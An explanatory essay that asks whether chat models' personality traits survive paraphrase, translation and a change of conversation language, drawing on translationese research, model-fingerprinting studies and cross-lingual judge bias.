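# Do Language Models' Personality Traits Live in Meaning or in Surface Wording?

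## What would it mean for a personality trait to live in meaning or in wording?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People who use these chatbots often describe them as they would describe colleagues, calling one warm, another blunt and another hesitant. A trait, in this sense, is a stable tendency in how a model responds. It could lie in the meaning of the replies, as a tendency to encourage, warn or disagree that would remain however one rephrased them. It could also be little more than a habit of using certain words and sentence structures, which rewording would remove. One way to find out is to paraphrase or translate the replies, or hold the conversation in another language, and see how much of the trait remains.

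Suppose the owner of a small bakery plans to sell bread by subscription from new premises, and asks a chat model for feedback on the business plan. The model replies:

> This is a promising plan, and the section on local suppliers is excellent. I think the sales forecast may be a little high, because it assumes every subscriber renews. I'd wait to sign the lease until you have three months of real renewal figures.

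Another writer, with instructions to keep the advice and change the words, might produce this:

> You're onto something good, and you've handled local sourcing very well. My one worry is that the revenue numbers could be slightly optimistic, since they leave out cancellations. It might be wise to hold off on the premises until you have a quarter of renewal data.

And here is a version that keeps the tone but changes the advice:

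> This is a promising plan, and the section on local suppliers is excellent. I think the sales forecast may be a little low, because it assumes hardly any subscribers renew. I'd sign the lease now rather than wait for three months of real renewal figures.

The version with the changed advice shares most of its words with the original but would lead an owner to sign the lease, while the paraphrase shares very few and would lead an owner to wait.

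We can separate a reply into three layers. Surface wording is the choice of words, phrasing, word order and formatting. Manner is how firmly or kindly the reply puts things. Content is what the reply asserts, advises and leaves out. All three versions have much the same manner, with praise before criticism and a "may" or a "slightly" to soften the criticism. The same advice in a blunter manner would be "The forecast is too high. Don't sign the lease until you have three months of renewals."

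The layers overlap, though. The blunt version drops the praise for the supplier section, which was a claim about the plan, so it removes some content along with the kindness. "Is too high" is also a stronger claim than "may be a little high", as well as a firmer way of talking. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued more generally in *The Status of Style* (1975) that some features of style are part of what someone says rather than how they say it.

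The same difficulty arises in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which shows several versions of one small model answering a question about where to buy steroids. Every version refuses, but one refuses gently, one sarcastically and one with a poetic image of rivers carving stone. The paper presents these as differences in manner rather than content, which is right if content means only whether the model refuses or complies. But the sarcastic version also points the user to legal supplements, and a protective one mentions legitimate medical uses, so the user learns different things from them. As a rough test, content has changed if a sensible reader would do or believe something different after reading the reply. Hedges, expressions such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weaken a claim, are a borderline case, and the bakery owner might well act differently on "may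 be" than on "is".

### Where an assistant's character comes from

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a network to predict how documents continue, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text in almost any voice but has no settled character of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. For example, to continue a forum argument plausibly, the network has to capture the participants' goals, writing styles and dispositions.

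Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers set up the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust the network to make the lines the developers prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its lines, as one distinguishes a character in a novel from the novelist. In their account, post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that the base model could already simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is, but the distinction is useful even if the rest is wrong. A persona is the character that a model presents in conversation. It may be the default assistant or a role that a user assigns in a prompt, such as a burnt-out employee writing an email.

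That last example comes from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he uses it to show what is distinctive about character training. A prompt changes the model's behaviour for the current conversation. Lambert describes character training as the part of post-training that changes the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to give the model a stable default persona. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) publicly described the practice and listed curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company hoped to instil in its Claude 3 models.

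Lambert's definition of what character training changes has broadened. Interconnects' *Character training* placed the traits in the manner of a response "rather than the content", while the textbook's 2026 text has "personality, values, and/or manner". Values are hard to confine to manner because they also affect what a model says. For example, a model trained to put encouragement above all may not mention the risk in the bakery owner's lease, which a model trained to be cautious would point out. The narrower definition fits better with an old complaint that post-training is "just style transfer", which only rephrases what the base model already knows. Lambert rejects the "just", arguing that style is central to what such training is worth to users. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether a style learned mainly in one language would appear in another. The answer depends partly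 on how developers carry out the training, and the published methods are discussed later, with the question of how deep it goes.

### Why developers care about other languages

Traits are useful in practice because developers can't write down the right reply to everything. In the words of TIME (2026), companies can at best "draw borders", and the models fill in the blanks. Anthropic argues that a model's dispositions determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations, so it treats character as a matter of safety as well as product design. A conversation in Hindi or Turkish may be a new situation if most of the character training was in English. A cautious disposition would still be present in that conversation, but a habit of writing "I'd wait" might not.

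Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) gives a hypothetical example similar to that of the bakery owner. Two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Without any way of noticing, they come away with different impressions of how good the plan is because the model framed its assessment differently.

Companies distinguish between what may vary in a model's behaviour and what may not. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization, the adaptation of a chatbot to a country, to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behaviour, makes a similar distinction. The model may adjust its default tone and style on implicit cues, but should depart from truthfulness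 and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims for a character that stays "fundamentally stable" while tone and approach adapt to the context, as a person can adjust style, language or even content to the listener and remain the same person.

These are targets that training may miss. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover. Character traits could have a similar problem. A model might learn to sound thoughtful in English by picking up the phrases that its trainers reward, and then not sound thoughtful in a language that lacks them.

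Not everyone wants the same assistant everywhere. The researcher Reshef Kera told the news site CTech that he doubts any single model can be aligned with all of humanity, because languages and cultures differ so much. The worry is that an assistant may answer in fluent Hebrew or Basque but still bring assumptions and a communication style from elsewhere. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, used the image of a well-liked traveller who adjusts to local customs without pandering when she spoke to Big Technology. Anthropic is not yet sure how much variation between languages is desirable. So a difference in manner between the Hindi and Russian replies is not automatically a fault, though a difference in whether the owner hears about the lease is much harder to defend.

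### Testing the text and testing the model

In *On linguistic aspects of translation*, the linguist Roman Jakobson (1959) counted both rewording within a language and translation between languages as kinds of translation. Both start from a finished text. The model has already written the bakery reply by the time someone paraphrases it or translates it into Russian, so these tests can only examine whether the trait survives in the text.

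Switching the language of the conversation instead tests the model, because the owner writes in Russian and the model has to compose a new reply in Russian. The two experiments are easy to confuse because both end with a Russian reply, but a positive result in either one doesn't guarantee a positive result in the other.

A competent translator can turn the English reply into a warm Russian one, so the warmth of that text does not depend on its English words. But the translation does not show whether the same model would have been warm to a Russian-speaking owner. It might have opened with the faulty forecast. If a model often makes puns, most of them will be lost in translation because a pun depends on the sound or double meaning of particular words. A test of the text will therefore place the trait in the wording. Yet the model may make new puns in Russian, Spanish and Korean, in which case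 its tendency to pun does not depend on any one language, even though each pun does.

Each kind of test has its own source of error. Translation cannot preserve meaning exactly, because languages differ in what their grammar requires a speaker to specify. The linguistics discussion list LINGUIST List reproduces Jakobson's example of the English sentence "I hired a worker". An accurate Russian translation requires knowing whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. The word "you" in the bakery reply raises a similar problem, since Russian has a familiar form and a polite one, and either choice will make the reply a little warmer or a little more distant than the English. Translated texts also tend to share peculiarities, known as translationese, which can be mistaken for a trait of the model or hide one.

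Studies that change the language of the conversation itself usually still involve translation. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) studied interpersonal advice by translating 600 English questions from a public forum into twelve other languages. They had eight models answer in those languages, then translated the answers into English to score them all with the same instruments. The models do work in the other languages, but because their replies are translated before scoring, any loss of kindness may come from either the model or the translator. Translating some English replies into another language and back with the same translator would show how much kindness is lost through translation alone.

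Won and Hu's design has two other features worth borrowing. First, they score how the advice is framed, including its formality and directness, separately from which action the model recommends. They measure the action with a separate task in which the model must choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less direct route. This keeps the style of the advice from affecting the measure of its content, though a choice from a short list may not match what the model would have advised in its own words. Second, they compare real conversations held in a language against the common shortcut of asking the model, in English, to answer as, say, a native Korean speaker. The shortcut assigns a persona without changing the language, so it tests how the model portrays Korean speakers, which may differ from how it treats them.

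### Three hypotheses

The first possibility is that traits are habits of wording, learned separately in each language. On this view, the warmth of the bakery reply consists of stock phrases like "a promising plan". Paraphrasing the reply should then remove the trait, leaving the text about as warm as the paraphraser's usual writing. Translating it should do the same, unless a very literal translator keeps the phrases. In a Russian conversation, the model would use whatever habits it had learned from Russian text. It might be warm, curt or ceremonious, and its English behaviour would not predict which. The intended character should also be weakest in languages with little training text.

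The rival view is that traits are dispositions independent of language. The model tends to encourage people and flag risks, using whatever words are available. A faithful paraphrase should leave such a trait nearly intact, and so should a good translation, apart from changes the other language's grammar requires. In the Russian conversation, the model should show the same tendency and, most importantly, give the owner the same warning about the lease. The prediction for manner is harder to pin down. German and Japanese speakers have different expectations, so equally kind replies in the two languages won't contain the same number of softening phrases. The count could therefore differ because the trait has vanished or because the model has adapted it well, and only judging the replies by local norms can show which.

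A positive result in the Russian conversation would not fully refute the wording view either. If developers had translated their English training examples into Russian, the model could have learned matching habits in the two languages that would look like one disposition. Requests unlike anything in the training examples would provide better evidence, because stock phrases would help little and the model would have to choose what to advise.

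Finally, traits may be a mixture, with the proportions differing from trait to trait. A favourite opening phrase would disappear at the first paraphrase. Warmth might survive both paraphrase and translation of a finished reply but still vary with the language of the conversation. A tendency to point out risks might persist through all three tests. This hypothesis seems the most plausible at first, but it is also the easiest to accept for bad reasons, because almost any set of results is some kind of mixture. It is only worth testing if it makes a specific prediction in advance. One reasonable prediction is that a trait persists to the degree that it consists in what the model asserts, advises or leaves out. This would be false if, for example, the pet phrases reappeared in translation in every language while the advice about the lease changed from one language to the next.

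## How can translation separate what a text says from how it is worded?

Translation replaces the words of a reply, but it also changes the text in unintended ways. If the warm bakery reply sounds cooler in Spanish, the warmth may have depended on the English wording, or the translator may have lost some of it. To tell which, we need to know how translation generally changes a text. Linguists have studied this for four decades, mostly in novels and parliamentary speeches, and their methods also work for chatbots with some changes.

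### What translation does to a text

In 1986 Martin Gellerstam studied Swedish novels translated from English and used the word "translationese" for the ways they differed from novels first written in Swedish. Rabinovich and Wintner (2015) explain in *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* that he meant a statistical phenomenon caused by the steady influence of the source language, not bad translation. Each sentence may be good Swedish, but over a whole book some words and constructions appear more often than in novels first written in Swedish, and others less often.

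In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, Kunilovskaya (2026) describes translationese as largely independent of translation quality, so hiring a better translator doesn't solve the problem. She also suggests that a text with no trace of translationese may be closer to a free adaptation than to a translation.

The best-known pattern is interference, the traces that the source language leaves in a translation. English speakers write "she raised her hand", while Spanish speakers normally write "levantó la mano", with "the" in place of "her". A translator working from English is more likely to write "levantó su mano", which is grammatical but sounds slightly foreign.

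Other patterns seem to appear whatever the two languages are. Wintner's tutorial *Translationese* (2016) lists simplification, explicitation and normalisation among these "translation universals", a term from the translation scholar Mona Baker. Simplification reduces variety, so a novelist's "bustling", "teeming" and "thronged" may all become "busy". Explicitation spells out what the original left the reader to infer, so "It rained. We stayed in" becomes "It rained, and therefore we stayed in." Normalisation replaces unusual wording with conventional wording, and a clipped "No lease. Not yet." might become "You should not sign the lease yet."

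A few extra uses of "therefore" in a chatbot's reply would make the model sound more methodical than it was. Normalisation could make a blunt model and a playful one sound alike.

### Training a classifier to recognise translations

Kunilovskaya notes that even translation experts struggle to tell translations from originals. Researchers therefore use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. They first collect texts in one language, half of them originals and half translations. Rabinovich and Wintner used English originals and English translations from French, taken from European Parliament proceedings, Canadian Parliament proceedings, literary classics and TED talks. They cut the texts into chunks of about 2,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), long enough for small differences in frequency to show.

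Researchers next turn each chunk into a list of numbers, called features. If the translations are about French farming, a program could score well by counting the word "Brittany" without learning anything about translation. Researchers therefore prefer to count function words such as "the", "of" and "whereas", which occur in texts on any subject. They also count sequences of three parts of speech, such as the determiner and two nouns in "the sales forecast". These counts reflect how the writer builds sentences, regardless of vocabulary.

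A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, then gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted counts. If the total is above a threshold, it labels the chunk "translated". Researchers test the classifier on chunks they held back from training. In Rabinovich and Wintner's experiments, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent, function words alone gave 96.3 to 98.1 per cent, depending on the collection, and part-of-speech triples gave 92.0 to 98.7 per cent.

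The weights also show which features most affect the result. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained such a classifier on German. Frequent use of the everyday word "auch" ("also"), the most heavily weighted feature at −0.327, pointed towards an original, while "äußerst" ("extremely"), at +0.200, pointed towards a translation. They also list the accuracies that Vered Volansky, Noam Ordan and Shuly Wintner had obtained using one kind of feature at a time. Function words and part-of-speech triples, which few readers would notice, gave 96 and 98 per cent, compared with 72 for variety of vocabulary and 65 for sentence length.

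Neural networks can detect translations more accurately in short texts, though partly by relying on what the texts are about. *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers on German paragraphs averaging 80 tokens, half of them translated from Spanish. A support vector machine with 108 hand-chosen features classified 73 per cent correctly, while BERT, a neural network that learns its own features, classified 92 per cent correctly. By the researchers' estimates, names of countries and places were among the words that most influenced BERT's decisions, presumably because a speech full of Spanish place names is more likely to have begun in Spanish. A classifier for warmth could similarly learn to detect topic instead, if a model's warm replies tend to be about bereavement and its cool ones about spreadsheets.

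The method's main weakness is that accuracy drops sharply on new kinds of text. When Rabinovich and Wintner trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another, accuracy using function words was only 56.2 to 64.3 per cent. It was about 60 per cent even between the European and Canadian parliaments, and training on two collections before testing on a third hardly helped. Accuracy can also drop when the source language is new. Rabinovich and Wintner cite an experiment by Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan in which classifiers were nearly perfect on translations from one language but in some cases fell below 60 per cent on translations from another.

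This is probably because genres differ from each other more than translations differ from originals. When Rabinovich and Wintner mixed the collections and had an algorithm group the chunks without labels, it grouped them by collection rather than by whether they were translated. A classifier trained on parliamentary speeches may therefore be of little use on a chatbot's advice about a lease.

### Do an author's traits survive translation?

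Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, asked whether a reader could still detect something about the author after translation. They tested gender, partly because nobody had labelled a suitable set of translated texts for other traits. They trained separate classifiers for originals, human translations and machine translations to tell men's speeches from women's using function words and part-of-speech triples. The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy. Guessing would again give 50.

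| Speeches and direction | Originals | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| European Parliament, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| European Parliament, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| European Parliament, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| TED talks, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 |

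Translation weakened the signal in every case, but by very different amounts. In the parliamentary speeches, most of it survived translation into English, but little survived translation out of English. Human translators preserved less of it than machines did, perhaps because the published proceedings were heavily edited or because the translators left traces of their own. More of it survived in the TED talks, which Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues attribute to the talks' more personal and emotional language.

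The markers that survived translation also differed from what an English reader would expect. "Must" was more typical of men in speeches first given in English, but more typical of women in English translations from French, because the French words it translated, "doit" and "doivent", were more typical of women. A classifier trained on ordinary English would therefore treat "must" in these translations as evidence for the wrong gender. Translation could distort signs of a personality trait in the same way. If one language uses a phrase as routine politeness and another uses it only among friends, a translated reply may seem warm or distant for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

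The researchers also built translation systems that took the speaker's gender into account, and the classifiers' accuracy rose by several points. For German to English it reached 76.6 per cent, slightly higher than for the German originals. They present this as better preservation of the author's traits, but the systems may instead have added gender markers. One system translated a male speaker's "vraiment" as "exactly", a word more typical of men in English, while the ordinary system used "really". This made the speaker easier to classify without making the translation more faithful. A translator told to preserve a model's warmth could likewise add warmth that the original text lacked.

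This study examined gender, which is not a personality trait, and its features deliberately excluded what the speakers were saying. The results therefore concern stylistic habits and don't show whether a speaker's caution or generosity would survive translation.

Evidence on individual authors is more encouraging. Aylin Caliskan and Rachel Greenstadt found that a classifier could still identify authors with over 90 per cent accuracy after two or three rounds of machine translation (cited in Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht, 2021, *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*). An author may be recognisable from many small habits, so losing some of them in translation need not hide who wrote the text. A model might likewise be recognisable from its translated replies, but that would not show that any particular trait had survived.

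### Comparing four texts

These methods suggest a way to test a chat model. Suppose we ask the model the bakery owner's question once in English and once in Spanish, and a judge scores the warmth of each reply from 0 to 100. A difference between the two scores could come from how the model replies in each language or from how the judge scores each language. Translating each reply into the other language gives four texts to compare. The scores here are invented.

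| Text | How it came about | Warmth (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| English reply | The model answers in English | 40 |
| Translated Spanish | A translator puts the English reply into Spanish | 46 |
| Direct Spanish | The model answers in Spanish | 58 |
| Translated English | A translator puts the direct Spanish reply into English | 50 |

The direct Spanish reply and the English reply score 18 points apart. Translating the English reply into Spanish raised its score from 40 to 46, so 6 of the 18 points come from translation and judging. The other 12 are the difference between two Spanish texts scored by the same judge, so we can attribute them to the model.

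This split is only exact if the translator neither adds nor removes warmth, and the translated English text lets us check that. Let *m* be how much warmer the model is in Spanish, *j* how many extra points the judge gives to Spanish, and *t* how much warmth a translation adds. If *t* is the same in both directions and the effects simply add up, then:

- translated Spanish minus English reply: *t* + *j* = 6
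- direct Spanish minus translated Spanish: *m* − *t* = 12
- translated English minus English reply: *m* + *t* = 10

Adding the last two lines gives 2*m* = 22, so *m* is 11, *t* is −1 and *j* is 7. The translator removed a little warmth, which made the model's own Spanish look one point warmer by comparison than it was.

The correction is small here, but it can be large. If the translated English had scored 30 instead of 50, the same arithmetic would give *m* = 1 and *t* = −11. The model would then be about equally warm in both languages, and almost all of the 12-point difference would come from the translator removing warmth.

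Round-trip translation, into another language and back, can test whether the effects add up. If they do, the English reply in the original example should score 38 after a round trip through Spanish, because it loses one point each way. A score far from 38 would mean that the simple model is wrong, for instance because the translator flattens very warm texts more than cool ones.

One bakery reply would prove little, since the model would write a different one next time. A study would need many questions and several replies to each. Content is easier to compare than manner. A reader can check whether each text tells the owner to wait before signing the lease, and a competent translation will rarely change the answer. If the direct Spanish reply leaves the warning out, the difference most likely comes from the model rather than the translation.

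### Do models write translated English?

The four-text design treats the direct Spanish reply as the model's own Spanish, but many models learned mostly from English text, so their Spanish may itself resemble a translation. Valentini and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. They trained a classifier for each language, using Wikipedia articles for Pashto and European Parliament speeches for the other four, some by native speakers and some by human translators. On held-back human texts, the classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate in the European languages and 87.5 per cent accurate in Pashto.

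They then gave two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the opening sentence of a parliamentary statement and asked each to continue it in the same style. For Pashto, the models wrote the opening of a Wikipedia article. This kept the genre close to the training texts, which made the classifiers less likely to fail on new kinds of text. For German and Spanish, native speakers also memorised the task and described it in their own words, so that translated instructions would not influence the models' wording.

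The German classifier labelled 60.2 per cent of Gemini's texts and 37.6 per cent of Llama's as translated. For Spanish, the figures were 56.6 and 34.7 per cent. The classifiers also labelled some of the models' English as translated. Interference from English can hardly explain that, which suggests that the classifiers were partly reacting to machine writing in general. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with speeches from confirmed native speakers, little or none of the models' English was labelled as translated, and their German was still labelled that way 18 to 26 percentage points more often than their English.

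That makes a real difference between languages likely, though its size is uncertain. The classifier must assign one of two labels, even to text that resembles neither group. Both models were well behind the best available by the time the study came out.

The models' Greek and Pashto looked less like translated text than their German and Spanish, even though far less text exists in Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the Greek and Pashto training data may contain fewer translations from English, or that the languages' freer word order leaves fewer visible traces of translation. The Pashto result is the weakest, because some of the supposedly native Wikipedia articles may have been translations themselves. The researchers leave open whether translationese comes from translated training data or from something like an internal translation out of English.

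Native speakers noticed much less of it. In a small sample of single sentences, the German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated. The models mostly avoided conspicuous words such as "äußerst" but used common ones such as "auch" at rates closer to those in translated text. So a reply can seem natural to a native speaker and still follow English patterns.

This strengthens the earlier worry that matching wording habits in two languages can look like a single disposition. If a model opens English replies with "Great question!" and Spanish ones with "¡Gran pregunta!", it may only have copied a translated phrase.

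A smaller study, Baluta's *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), examined both the content and the phrasing of a model's answers. Baluta put 12 questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times in each of six languages (English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German), for a total of 216 responses. Baluta, a professional language assessor, translated the questions, aiming to make them sound natural, and assessed a selection of the answers.

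One question was about meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian replies left out the customs a Romanian would expect, such as the *parastas*, an Orthodox memorial service, and *coliva*, a sweet wheat dish that mourners share. Baluta thought they read like a good translation of an English template. Other replies were more local. When asked about emotional support, Claude gave a national crisis line number only in German. It explained neural networks using darts in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French.

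Baluta's example of distinctively Romanian writing is less clear-cut. In a description of a rainy city, the Romanian reply has umbrellas blooming on the pavements like mushrooms after rain, which Baluta calls a Romanian folk simile. But the English reply that Baluta quotes also has umbrellas blooming, like dark flowers. The two replies seem to adapt the same image to each language, although with so few replies the similarity could be a coincidence.

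The study has no translated texts for comparison, which would help interpret its finding on length. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205, which Baluta takes as a sign that French speakers may be getting more information. But German joins into one word what French writes as several, so the same content takes fewer words. Translating the English replies into both languages would show how much of the difference remains when the content is the same. The more interpretive findings are also hard to check because only one person assessed the replies. For instance, Baluta writes in one place that the Spanish replies to an ambiguous question chose an interpretation without saying so, and in another that they asked the user for more context.

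### Separating values from language

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, designed UniVaR to try to measure values independently of language. They wrote 4,296 questions covering 87 human values, paraphrased each four times, and put the questions to 15 models in up to 25 languages. They then used a program to translate all the questions and answers into English.

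UniVaR is a neural network that converts these English texts into lists of numbers. It was trained on answers from eight of the models to give similar numbers to two sets of answers from the same model in the same language, and different numbers to answers from any other combination of model and language. Because the two sets could contain different questions and paraphrases, the researchers hoped that they would have only values in common. On new questions, UniVaR correctly identified both the model and the language an answer came from about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best general-purpose alternative and under 1 per cent for guessing.

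This success could come from values or from traces of the original language, which can survive translation into English. Murauer and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the original language of English texts, some written in English and the rest machine-translated from nine other languages. The classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate on texts longer than 1,000 words, but only 34 to 44 per cent accurate on texts of up to 50 words. Some of this accuracy may reflect subject matter, because the texts came from news, websites and Wikipedia in each language.

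In the first of two checks, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR on questions that have little to do with values, such as a request to program a search algorithm in Python. Its accuracy fell substantially, as it should if UniVaR mainly tracks values. But an answer that is mostly code also contains fewer phrases that could reveal the language, so this check is not decisive.

The second check tested for translationese directly, by using UniVaR to predict the source language of English translations from the European Parliament. It was right 8.4 per cent of the time, while the alternatives scored between 12.3 and 17.6. When the researchers rearranged the text into the question-and-answer form used in its training, UniVaR's accuracy doubled to 17.1 per cent, still below most of the alternatives. UniVaR therefore seems to pick up less translationese than ordinary methods. But the doubling calls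 for caution, because real chatbot answers resemble the training data even more closely than the rearranged speeches do.

UniVaR's training also treats ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as having different values, and rewards the network for telling them apart using any available clue. UniVaR therefore can't show on its own that a model's values change with the language.

Individual answers can be more persuasive. When asked in English whether to take an experimental vaccine or wait, ChatGPT declined to give personal medical advice and recommended seeing a professional. When asked in Chinese, it recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible. A reader might well act differently on these answers, and translation alone seems unlikely to have produced the difference. But a single pair of answers does not show how often such differences occur.

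### Translated questions and uneven judges

Most cross-language tests begin with a translated question, which can carry traces of English. A model may respond to it in a more English style than it would use with a Spanish speaker's own message. A Spanish baker, for example, might write less formally than the translation does, and might ask about a local type of lease that no English question mentions.

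When native speakers rewrite the instructions from memory, as Valentini's did, they remove the translated wording but keep the foreign situation. Collecting questions that Spanish speakers have asked would avoid both problems, but those questions wouldn't match the English ones, so a difference in warmth might come from what people were asking. A sensible study would use both translated and collected questions. If the model is warmer in Spanish only when the questions are translations, the translated questions are probably the cause.

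The language model that researchers often use to judge replies can also distort the results. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) showed that such judges apply different standards to different languages. Four model judges rated the quality of the same questions and answers, professionally translated from English into 22 languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. In general, languages with less training text received higher scores.

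Half a point is an eighth of that scale, or about 12 points on the 0-to-100 scale of the bakery example. That is as large as the whole difference that the first calculation attributed to the model. The newer judges that Zhou and colleagues tried were no more consistent. GPT-4.1-mini showed gaps of about 0.6 points, and Qwen3-32B's gap reached 1.28 on questions about safety. The judges gave higher scores where they were less certain about the text, but uncertainty explained only part of the pattern.

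These were ratings of quality, and a judge that overrates quality in Hindi may not overrate warmth. The correction must therefore come from the same judge's ratings of the same trait, which the translated texts in the four-text design provide. Even then, a judge may misunderstand one language more often than another, and no fixed correction can repair that. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) similarly notes that a judge's competence and cultural assumptions, as well as its strictness, may vary by language.

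Zhou and colleagues found that judges fairly consistently picked the better of two answers in the same language, often with accuracy above 90 per cent. It may therefore be safer to show a judge the translated Spanish reply and the direct Spanish reply side by side, and ask which is warmer, than to compare scores across languages. The alternative is to translate everything into English before scoring, as Won and Hu did. The judge then reads only one language, but if the translator drops a "perhaps", the model will seem more confident than it was.

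## Can a model be recognised after its text is paraphrased or translated?

Asking which model wrote a reply avoids the problem of uneven judges, because the experimenters already know the answer. If a classifier can still identify the model after the reply is paraphrased or translated, something distinctive has survived the change of wording. It may not be a personality trait, and most of the difficulty is working out what it is.

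*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, much as researchers do to detect translationese. On one collection of essays, these simple counts were enough to separate ChatGPT, Claude and human writers fairly reliably. The paper calls a model's pattern of counts its fingerprint.

### Five chatbots, rewritten

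In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can be recognised after its text is rewritten. They put the same questions to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o (the model then behind ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model and trained a neural network on 10,000 of each model's replies to identify which model wrote them. The network correctly identified the model for 97.1 per cent of the remaining replies, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

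Unlike the translationese classifiers, this method remained accurate on new material. Sun and colleagues trained it on four smaller models' replies to one set of questions and tested it on their replies to another, and accuracy stayed between 88 and 99 per cent.

They then altered the chat models' replies in several ways.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1 |
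| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

Another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrased, translated and summarised the texts. The researchers trained a new classifier for each row of the table. They trained the classifier for the Chinese texts on Chinese translations, so its score shows that the five sets of translations differ from one another, but not that the same clues identify a model in both English and Chinese.

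### Why the percentages can't be divided up

Accuracy on the original replies was 77.1 points above guessing. It fell to 68.9 points above guessing, or 89 per cent of the original margin, when the words were shuffled, and to 71.8 points, or 93 per cent, when the replies were translated into Chinese. These percentages add up to 182, so the table does not divide a model's identity into separate shares for wording and meaning.

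The shares overlap because one habit can leave several clues. Suppose one model nearly always warns the bakery owner about the lease and another hardly ever does. A shuffled reply from the first model would still contain the words "lease" and "wait", and a Chinese translation would still contain the warning. A classifier given either version could identify the model by the same habit.

Habits of wording can also survive translation. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude often used phrases such as "according to the text". A consistent translator will turn "Certainly" into the same Chinese word each time, and a classifier trained on the translations can learn that word instead. Formatting probably survived too, since the instruction, "Translate the above text into Chinese", didn't ask for headings or bullet points to be removed.

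Removing several such clues at once can show how far they overlap. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did this with eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They put about 800 questions to each model and trained a simpler classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

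| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 81.4 |
| Paraphrased | 71.9 |
| Stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 55.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered recognition by about 10 points, stripping by 14, and both together by 26. The separate losses add up to nearly the combined loss, so the two operations seem to remove mostly different clues. A paraphrase therefore leaves much of the surface of a reply in place. Modarres and colleagues had told the paraphrasing model to keep the tone, formality and broad organisation into paragraphs and lists.

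Even after both operations, accuracy was more than four times chance, but it depended heavily on the length of the text. With only 50 words of altered text, the classifier was right 22 to 27 per cent of the time, so a single short reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

### Is it meaning that survives?

Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording for recognising a model. The translation results show that a classifier can recognise a model without the English words. But a translation preserves many things besides the meaning of individual statements, including the choice and order of points and the reply's length and level of detail.

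One of their examples shows how ordinary these differences can be. A user wants a substitute for Brie in a recipe with beef and apple. GPT-4o suggests five cheeses, starting with Camembert and Taleggio. Another model suggests seven, starting with goat cheese and feta, and adds advice on adjusting the quantities. Translated into Chinese, one reply would still list five cheeses and the other seven, and a classifier could use that difference. The extra advice is also a difference in content, but neither reply is noticeably kinder, bolder or more honest.

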